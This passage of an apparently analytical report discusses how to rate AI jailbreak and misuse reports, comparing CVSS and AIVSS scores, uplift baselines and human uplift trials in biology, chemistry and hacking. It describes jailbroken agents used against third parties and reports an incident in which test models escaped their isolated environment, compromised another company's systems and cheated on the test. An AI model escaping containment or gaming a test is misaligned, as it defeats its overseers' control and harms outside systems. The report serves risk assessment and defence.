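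Suppose anyone on the internet can get any customer's name, address and purchases from the chatbot. If the rater treats that as a serious leak, the CVSS metrics are the same as Heartbleed's and so is the score, 8.7. So:

AARS = (10 − 8.7) × 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.50

AIVSS = (8.7 + 0.50) × 1.00 = 9.2

That moves the flaw from High to Critical. Strong defences would bring it down to 6.2, or Medium. This is odd, because OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor that the agent's features add to, and 6.2 is well below 8.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

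AIVSS scores also bunch near the top. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three as Critical, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and the other three as High. The biggest increase, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for an online assistant that an attacker gradually manipulates into giving inaccurate answers. OWASP reads such a jump as a sign that the operator should limit the agent's memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on the original flaw. That advice is sensible, but "High" looks too severe for this example because the assistant has no tools and the harm is still only wrong answers.

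### No factor for what the attacker could do anyway

The ten factors all describe the agent, and none covers what an attacker could do without the flaw. The threat multiplier reflects whether an exploit exists, and the mitigation factor reflects how well the operator has defended the system. OWASP uses the word "uplift" for the points that the agent's features add to the score, not for the attacker's gain.

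In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses leaked data to create a deepfaked identity, then uses it through an agent to extort a chief executive. The CVSS score is 7.4, and the AIVSS score is 9.3, which is rated Critical. OWASP doesn't consider whether the attacker could have made an equally convincing deepfake with other software. If a free program could do it, the agent has added little, but the AIVSS score is still 9.3.

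The formula gives even stranger results for a jailbreak that yields dangerous text, because the score does not depend on what the text says. The CVSS score is 0.0, so with the default multipliers the AIVSS score is 0.97 times the sum of the factors. A simple chatbot with a sum of 3 scores 2.9, and an agent with the maximum on every factor scores 9.7.

These reports need a scale that starts from the attacker's gain, such as CJS or the Frontier Model Forum framework that Ferreira reported on. Anthropic also considers this gain when deciding what Fable 5 should block. It treats finding software vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find them.

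### When a jailbroken agent attacks someone else

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a hosted coding agent and orders it to break into a hospital's network. The agent carries out the attack, but scoring the jailbreak as a system flaw, with the hospital as an affected system, could overstate its impact. In its guidance, OWASP tells raters to consider every system a compromised agent can reach through its tools, which would encourage this scoring. An agent with open internet access can reach a vast number of servers, including ones it could not break into. Almost any jailbreak of such an agent could therefore get the highest impact rating, however bad the agent was at hacking.

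This case needs an uplift judgement because the criminal is using the agent as a tool and might have used a different agent, ordinary hacking software or a hired expert instead. The rater has to estimate how much more likely the break-in became because this agent was available. The attack alone also doesn't prove that a safeguard failed. Anthropic points out that professional testers break into systems as part of their daily work, and that whether a break-in is legitimate depends on who does it and with what authorisation.

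The answer changes if the agent has access that the criminal lacks. Suppose the hospital has given the agent a login to maintain the billing software, and the jailbreak lets the criminal use that login. No rival model has that login, however good it is at hacking. So the rater can treat the report as a system flaw, with the hospital's network as an affected system, and needn't survey what other models can do.

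Reports can be sorted by whether the attacker gains access or ability. Both are uplift in the broad sense. A rater can usually find out what the attacker had permission to open before the attack, and CVSS already requires comparing that with what the attack let them open. It is far harder to find out what the attacker was already able to do.

Some reports involve both kinds of flaw. Someone who copies a confidential model has harmed its developer, and Microsoft would rate that as Critical. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's classifiers or account checks, so the theft may give attackers new abilities. Such a report should get two ratings, and the more urgent one should set the speed of the response. Averaging them would hide the more serious problem, and adding them would mix two different scales. The developer needs to keep both ratings because the problems have different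 fixes, and preventing further copying doesn't stop the thief from using the existing copy.

A case with no outside attacker is harder to sort. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI's preliminary account was that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody used the models to attack Hugging Face, so a rater has no attacker's uplift to measure. The vulnerability the models exploited is an ordinary system flaw, and CVSS can score it, including the direct effects of exploiting it on other systems.

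That score wouldn't reflect the models' tendency to break out, which is a problem with their behavior that needs a separate investigation. But the episode still matters for rating later jailbreaks of the same models, because it is evidence of what the models can do, and therefore of what someone who got past their safeguards might be able to use.

### A procedure for sorting

A rater can sort most reports with a few questions:

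1. What is the worst result that the evidence supports, and who would suffer it?
2. Does the attacker gain access to data, accounts or equipment through the AI system, or stop it from working? If so, score the report with CVSS. AIVSS can add detail about an agent, but keep the original CVSS score beside it.
3. Does the attacker gain knowledge, skill or labour that they could use against someone else? If so, judge the uplift.
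4. If the answer to both of those questions is yes, give two ratings and act on the more urgent one.
5. If the answer to both is no, could the output still hurt the person reading it or damage the operator's reputation? Handle that under a content policy.

The fifth question matters because a report can score zero on both CVSS and uplift and still be important. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm may do terrible damage.

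Sending a report the wrong way can change its rating completely. The AIVSS scores below use the default multipliers:

| Report | Scored as a system flaw | Judged by uplift | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order-lookup chatbot reveals customers' details | AIVSS 9.2, Critical | Probably no gain in hacking ability, so CJS-0 | System flaw |
| A jailbroken chatbot with a factor sum of 3 writes an expert-level attack that attackers can't get elsewhere | AIVSS 2.9, Low | Top score for capability gain if misuse would be severe | Uplift |
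| A jailbroken agent with the maximum on every factor finds Log4Shell today | AIVSS 9.7, Critical | No gain, so CJS-0 | Uplift |

The mistake in the first row would leave customers' data exposed on the grounds that the flaw taught the attacker nothing new about hacking. The mistake in the second would put a dangerous jailbreak near the bottom of the queue. The mistake in the third might lead a developer to rush out a stricter classifier that blocks legitimate security work and prevents almost no harm.

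Raters who can't tell which kind of report they have should start with CVSS, which is usually quicker because the evidence is in the system's permissions and logs. If the score is low, they shouldn't close the report until someone has also considered uplift.

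## Setting the baseline: what an attacker could already do

To judge uplift, a rater has to decide what the attacker already has. Two careful raters can disagree completely about the same output if one compares it with a search engine and the other with the best free model.

### Six possible baselines

Suppose a jailbreak of a hosted model helps a small criminal gang write a working exploit for a newly announced flaw in file-sharing software. With the jailbreak, the gang succeeds 40% of the time. The rater rates uplift of 30 percentage points or more as High, 15 to 29 as Medium, 5 to 14 as Low, and anything smaller as None. All these numbers are invented. Each row of the table adds to what the gang has in the rows above.

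| What the gang already has | Success without the jailbreak | Uplift | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge and no AI | 2% | 38 points | High |
| A search engine | 5% | 35 points | High |
| Specialist tools, such as vulnerability scanners | 12% | 28 points | Medium |
| Open-weight models | 28% | 12 points | Low |
| Other companies' public models with their safeguards on | 30% | 10 points | Low |
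| The same companies' models, jailbroken | 39% | 1 point | None |

The jailbreak does the same thing in every row. (The table keeps the 40% fixed for simplicity, although better tools would probably raise that figure too.)

A baseline without AI shows how much AI as a whole has changed the threat, which is why Murray and colleagues chose it for their cyberattack models. Nobody can now observe a world without AI, so modellers have to reconstruct one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and specialists then review the estimates. As a check on the reviewers, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them.

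Search engines and scanners were a reasonable baseline when chatbots were weak, but in 2026 a gang could also download a capable model for free.

Open-weight models have published weights, so anyone can run a copy. Users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so these models are the most certain part of a modern baseline. Hosted models are less certain because their developers can change them or switch them off.

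The last row is the most contentious. Anthropic's draft scale measures gain against scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which leaves open whether a rival's jailbroken model counts. If it does, and one prompt works equally well on two developers' models, each developer can rate the jailbreak None because attackers could use the other's model. Yet if both developers fixed it, the gang's success rate might fall from 40% to 30%.

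*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London non-profit GovAI, describes a legal parallel. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable. Similarly, when a jailbreak works on several models, it makes sense to rate it once for all of them, against what attackers could still do if every developer fixed it.

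### When an alternative counts as available

A jailbreak can add risk even if another model could already do the same task. Some company policies allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has already released a similar model with weak ones. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which weakening safeguards in this way leaves the risk of misuse unchanged, and the same conditions apply to jailbreaks.

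An alternative belongs in the baseline only if attackers know about it and can switch to it without much trouble. Many people have heard of famous chatbots but few follow releases of open-weight models, so a jailbreak of a famous chatbot may help people who would never have found the substitute. Switching can also be difficult, because running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some technical skill, while a hosted model needs only a browser.

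The third condition is that using both models together gives no extra benefit. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at finding a flaw and another at writing the exploit. A jailbreak can then give an attacker a lot of uplift even if each model alone would score about the same.

An attacker's baseline also depends on which models the attacker can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it to only around 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public versions of its strong model, GPT-5.5. A criminal gang could not use either model at full strength, so the gang's baseline included nothing from Mythos Preview and only whatever help GPT-5.5 gave with its guardrails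 on.

The baseline therefore differs between attacker groups, just as success rates do. A ransomware gang could easily afford the roughly $300 that FAR.AI needed to break a rival model's safeguards, but the cost might deter a bored teenager.

### Running the comparison

In a fair comparison, the jailbroken model and every alternative get the same task, number of attempts, budget and judge.

Changing the task can easily hide a difference between models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test by AISLE, a company that hunts for bugs with AI. Its founder took code snippets from Anthropic's public examples of Mythos Preview's discoveries and gave them to other models, including small ones. All eight models caught a memory bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. This shows that weaker models can recognise the bug when given the right passage,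 but an attacker starts with a whole operating system and doesn't know which passage to look at. A test that uses only faulty code also can't show how often a model raises false alarms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models by giving them the same 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The tasks covered vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography.

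A model's benchmark score can depend as much on the number of attempts allowed as on the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, draws on benchmarks that count attempts differently. Most report the average success rate per attempt, but one of OpenAI's tests counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts works. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts would score 20% on the first kind of test and 93% on the second (1 − 0.8¹²). A rater who took one model's score from each kind would see a 73-point gap between two equally capable models.

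Grading rules can also create a gap. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model must crash a program by using a particular flaw, and crashes that still happen after that flaw is patched don't count. When any flaw is allowed, frontier models cause a crash at least 95% of the time, according to Anthropic figures that Epoch AI cites.

Effort is harder to equalise. A developer that wants a low rating has a reason to try hard with rival models, as Anthropic may have done when it reproduced the Fable 5 outputs on other models, while a researcher hoping for a bounty has a reason to give up on the alternatives early. Publishing the prompts, tools and spending for each side would let others compare the effort, though the jailbreak may have to stay confidential.

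### The marginal-risk framework

Much of this reasoning comes from an argument about whether to restrict open-weight models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, wrote that the critical question was how much risk these models add to the risk from closed models or older technology. They found little evidence either way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into six steps:

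1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six couldn't show an increase in risk by themselves, though that didn't make them wrong. Stanford HAI, which published the 2023 brief, calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it didn't compare open models with closed ones or with a web search.

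Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had existed for decades, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images. But people could tune open models to depict a specific person, and then anybody could use the result, in many cases on a phone. A much easier method can therefore help attackers a great deal even when they already have another.

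The verdict on software vulnerabilities is out of date. It depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. AISI reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. The steps are still useful, but the answers need to include the date they were reached.

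The main change needed for jailbreaks of hosted models is to count the developer's own fix as a defence in the fifth step. Open-weight models lack this defence.

A later paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), accepts the approach but adds that increases should be stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The table above uses percentage points for this reason. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the gang's success rate but adds much less harm than going from 30% to 40%. The paper also points out that nobody had settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own models or only its competitors'.

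### Fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to set the baseline. A developer can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, or a moving one that counts only what its model adds to everything available at the time of the assessment.

A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those changes, but one irresponsible release can shift it for everybody. It also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large one.

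Developers disagreed about which baseline to use. In June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic measured its models against a fixed 2023 baseline before taking safeguards into account. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that attackers couldn't achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Microsoft included the open-weight models available at the time in its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify their baseline. Without that information, readers can't tell what a claim of "no significant uplift" is relative to.

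In Anthropic's Log4Shell cases, the baseline moves with what attackers can already do, so the same output rates lower today than in December 2021. The capability gain is now zero, and under Anthropic's rules that ends the scoring, however easy or widely known the jailbreak is. If the baseline were fixed in early December 2021, the rating would stay high, and the developer would keep working to stop its model from finding a flaw that scanners already detect.

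The rating of zero uplift applies only to Log4Shell. A model that identifies Log4Shell today may be remembering it from training, but one that could have found the flaw unaided in 2021 might now find an equally bad one that nobody knows about. The rater would need to try the jailbreak on code whose flaws aren't public before concluding that it gives attackers nothing.

An invented case shows the opposite failure. Expected harm from cyberattacks starts at 100 units a year. Five developers then release models in turn, and each raises the harm by 5% over the level before:

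| Release | Expected harm | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 115.8 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |

If a rule required a review for any rise in harm above 10%, a moving baseline would never trigger one. A fixed baseline would trigger one at the second release, when the total rise is 10.25%. If the pattern continued, harm would more than double by the fifteenth release, even though no developer had done anything that looked serious.

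### What each baseline is good for

Some critics reject the moving baseline outright. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares a developer to a badly run virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which could hardly justify its carelessness by pointing to other careless laboratories. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

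Transport has a rule that looks like a moving baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the European principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is added to those already in use, so their risks can add up.

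*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns especially about open-weight releases. If each developer can justify a release by pointing to the last one, risk could grow exponentially, and nobody could withdraw the models afterwards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a similar problem when developers include models they expect from competitors in the baseline, since each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

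The argument for a moving baseline is that total risk depends on several developers, so one company can't control it. In 2026 Anthropic cited this collective action problem when it dropped a commitment to bring its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expressed concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but judged that honesty about constraints was better than retaining promises that nobody would follow in practice.

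For rating a jailbreak, much of this disagreement disappears if raters use a moving baseline to measure what fixing one model would achieve and a fixed baseline to measure the threat society faces. In the gang example, uplift is 28 points over a fixed baseline of search engines and specialist tools, and 10 points over a moving baseline that also includes open-weight models and other public models with their safeguards on. Other models already provide the 18 points of help that make up the difference, so fixing this jailbreak would not remove it.

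A developer with a queue of jailbreaks should use the figure of 10, to prioritize those where a fix would make a difference. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals should use the figure of 28. Publishing both would also expose risk creep, an industry-wide problem that no single developer's rating will reveal. It would show up as ratings that stay low year after year against a moving baseline but climb against a fixed one.

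### Months ahead of trend

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured gain in a different unit, months ahead of trend, to test whether Mythos Preview was the leap that Anthropic had described. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the trend in models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

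Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The best models had nearly maxed out any suitable benchmark for finding unknown flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a better model or just more searching, because Anthropic's programme to give defenders access to Mythos Preview included up to $100 million in usage credits.

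The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, offered evidence against a big leap in finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in code that other AI scanners had already searched. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain and probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

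Measuring a model's lead in months, rather than in benchmark points, suggests how long the lead will last. On the trend alone, leading models would reach Mythos Preview's April 2026 level in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. But the trend line tracks the best models, including some that attackers can't use. A 7-month lead in exploiting browsers may also mean far more harm than a 7-month lead in solving practice puzzles. Finally, the estimate describes a whole model, so it is an upper limit for a jailbreak that unlocks only part of what the model can do.

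The same episode shows how easily people can misjudge the baseline. Anthropic had expected a lead of six to 18 months over other companies, but within weeks Axios was reporting that OpenAI wasn't far behind. Epoch AI found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others had used tests too easy to show a difference between the two models. A rater who trusted those comparisons would have lowered the rating of a Mythos Preview jailbreak too soon.

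### When to redo a rating

Open-weight models are the most important reason to revisit a rating, because once one of them matches the jailbroken model, attackers permanently have access to the same help. In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model best at hacking, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and like Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks.

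A rating that depends on frontier-level help should therefore expire after about four months unless someone renews it. Raters for long, multi-step attacks could wait a little longer, since open-weight models lag further behind on those. Some events should bring the review forward:

| Event | Likely effect on the moving-baseline rating |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the jailbroken model on the same tasks | Falls, and stays down |
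| Someone publishes the flaw or exploit that the jailbreak revealed | Falls for that output, though perhaps not for others |
| People fine-tune an existing open-weight model to make it better at attacks | Falls |
| A rival developer fixes the jailbroken model that attackers could have used instead | Rises |
| The same prompt works on a more capable successor | Rises |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports setting such triggers in advance, because a comparison made on release day doesn't show how much harm an open-weight model can do later. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model's stronger reasoning made misuse more practical, and users could weaken its safeguards further by fine-tuning it.

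Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that progress in open-weight models makes the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. This underrates a delay of a few months, which defenders can use to find and patch flaws before attackers can find them. A jailbreak that gives attackers this ability early takes that time away, so its severity rating should stay high until open-weight models catch up and then fall.

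## Measuring uplift for novices and experts

An uplift study compares how well people do a task using a model with how well similar people do it without one. It measures the two success rates that the added-harm formula subtracts, so it gives the most direct evidence of uplift a rater can get. Few such studies exist, and many tested models that are now more than a year old.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

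*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift study in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups.

The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the control group could use only the internet. For the control group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

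Participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received a goal for each task but no instructions. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure of success would be completing three core tasks. The staff who tested the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main analysis kept the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so neither group could look better by losing its weakest members.

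The models ran without their safety classifiers. This is the right setting for judging a jailbreak because it shows how much a model can help someone who gets past the safeguards. With safeguards on, a poor result could mean either that the model was little help or that it refused.

In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the control group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made people much less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

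Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the control group. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

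### Plans on paper

In most studies of biological and chemical weapons, participants write a plan instead of doing laboratory work. Plans are cheaper to test, and nobody has to practise a dangerous skill.

In 2023, the research institute RAND had 15 small teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. It published the results in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial and reports no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

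In a 2024 trial, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of 50 biologists with doctorates and half of 50 students. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trials gave the first sign of a large effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues put the uplift at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to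 require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a much larger study of their own, for Amazon, on a model the company had not yet released. They asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to write attack plans in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. One group worked with the model from the start, and another had only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

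Before seeing the results, Amazon decided to count uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then added safeguards in that field and found no material uplift when it repeated the test.

Raters need to compare a jailbreak's output with what people produce without the model, because impressive output alone isn't evidence of uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 69% of the chemical plans, slightly more than for the radiological ones, yet Amazon found no material uplift in chemistry.

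### Problems on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico") and ranged from multiple-choice questions on virology to programming problems with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and each worked in only one condition.

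AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (successes divided by failures) by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, from about 5% to just over 17%. Raters need the gain of about 12 percentage points for the added-harm formula.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the novices.

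Zhang et al. and Hong et al. both studied novices and used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The most likely reason their results differed so much is the kind of work the novices did. A model can answer a question on a screen, but it can't hold a pipette or see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy unless someone sends it a photograph. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A written plan can also hide these practical difficulties, because experts can only estimate whether it would work.

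Novices also got less help from the models than they could have. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. A criminal who had learned to use the models well might therefore gain more than the average participant in these trials.

### Trials of hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking, run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical people. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the overall effects were not statistically significant.

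In this trial, safeguards refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore probably understates how much the models could have helped someone with a good jailbreak.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, and did less to speed up the later steps. If they are right, a jailbreak could increase harm mainly by keeping people from giving up early.

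By April 2026 the findings were out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The models were newer, but the switch from chatbots to agents probably mattered as much, because an agent types the commands itself instead of telling a beginner what to type.

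*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a big effect in a trial with people using an agent. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated.

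People with AI scored 66 points on average, against 27 for those without, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got from the outer part of the network to the internal part, compared with three of the 20 without. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, so a very good hacker could still outscore everyone who had this agent.

### What the control group had

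These trials mostly compare people who have access to AI with people who don't, and that is getting harder. Ordinary search engines now answer many questions with AI. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported using it occasionally to help them study.

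Strictly blocking the control group from using AI gives a clean measurement, but few attackers still work without AI. Letting the control group use AI search is more realistic, but the result depends on which AI tools each person used. Researchers can solve both problems by adding a third group whose members all use the best model that attackers can get without the jailbreak. The jailbreak's uplift is then the difference in performance between that group and the group with the jailbroken model.

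Anthropic's 2025 trials come closest to this design because they covered two models. If the ratios for Opus 4 (2.53) and Sonnet 4 (1.70) use the same control group, people with Opus 4 did about 1.5 times as well as people with Sonnet 4. An attacker who could already use Sonnet 4 without safeguards would have gained far less than a 2.53-fold improvement from a jailbreak of Opus 4.

### How much a small trial can miss

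A trial needs many people if few of them succeed. Suppose each group has 75 people and the true success rate is about 5% in both. The margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 75 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 75) = 0.07

The 95% interval therefore extends about 7 percentage points either way. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would usually miss it. An 80% chance of detecting that doubling would require about 430 people in each group, and in the laboratory trial each of them would have needed bench space for eight weeks.

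Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The observed rates were much lower, and at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The table gives some of the results in percentage points. The interval for Zhang and colleagues is derived from their odds ratio, assuming 5% accuracy without AI. The other intervals use the simple formula above, which is only approximate when there are few successes, and the last interval doesn't account for the pairing.

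| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | −9 to +6 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 | −2 to +29 |
| Biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | just over 17% | +12 | +7 to +22 |
| Reaching the internal network (Yu and colleagues) | 15% | 65% | +50 | +24 to +76 |

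On the gang example's scale, where Low starts at 5 points, Medium at 15 and High at 30, the core laboratory result fits either None or Low. The result for growing cells fits anything from None to Medium. The hacking trial had only 40 people. A trial that small can't rule out a small uplift, but this effect was large enough to confirm a rating of at least Medium.

Raters should therefore never assign a rating of None solely because a study found no statistically significant uplift. They should also consider how bad it would be if the true effect were at the top of the confidence interval. An uplift of six percentage points would matter little for defacing websites but would be terrible for releasing a pathogen.

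Scoring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, makes a real effect easier to detect in a small trial. But partial progress toward a weapon does not itself hurt anyone. Evidence of it is most useful when it shows that AI gets people past the step where most of them used to fail.

### Tests with experts

Experts are scarcer than undergraduates, so studies of them are much smaller. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, by having seven chemists with doctorates work on a chemical weapons task with the model, while three more had only the internet. It reported significant uplift over the internet-only group and called the level moderate. With three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result a great deal.

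Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a heavy user of language models, attempted a similar exercise in biology. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all five plans had critical gaps when checked closely.

Anthropic's most striking result came from a defensive exercise in which six pairs had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each pair had a biologist and a language model expert, and used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

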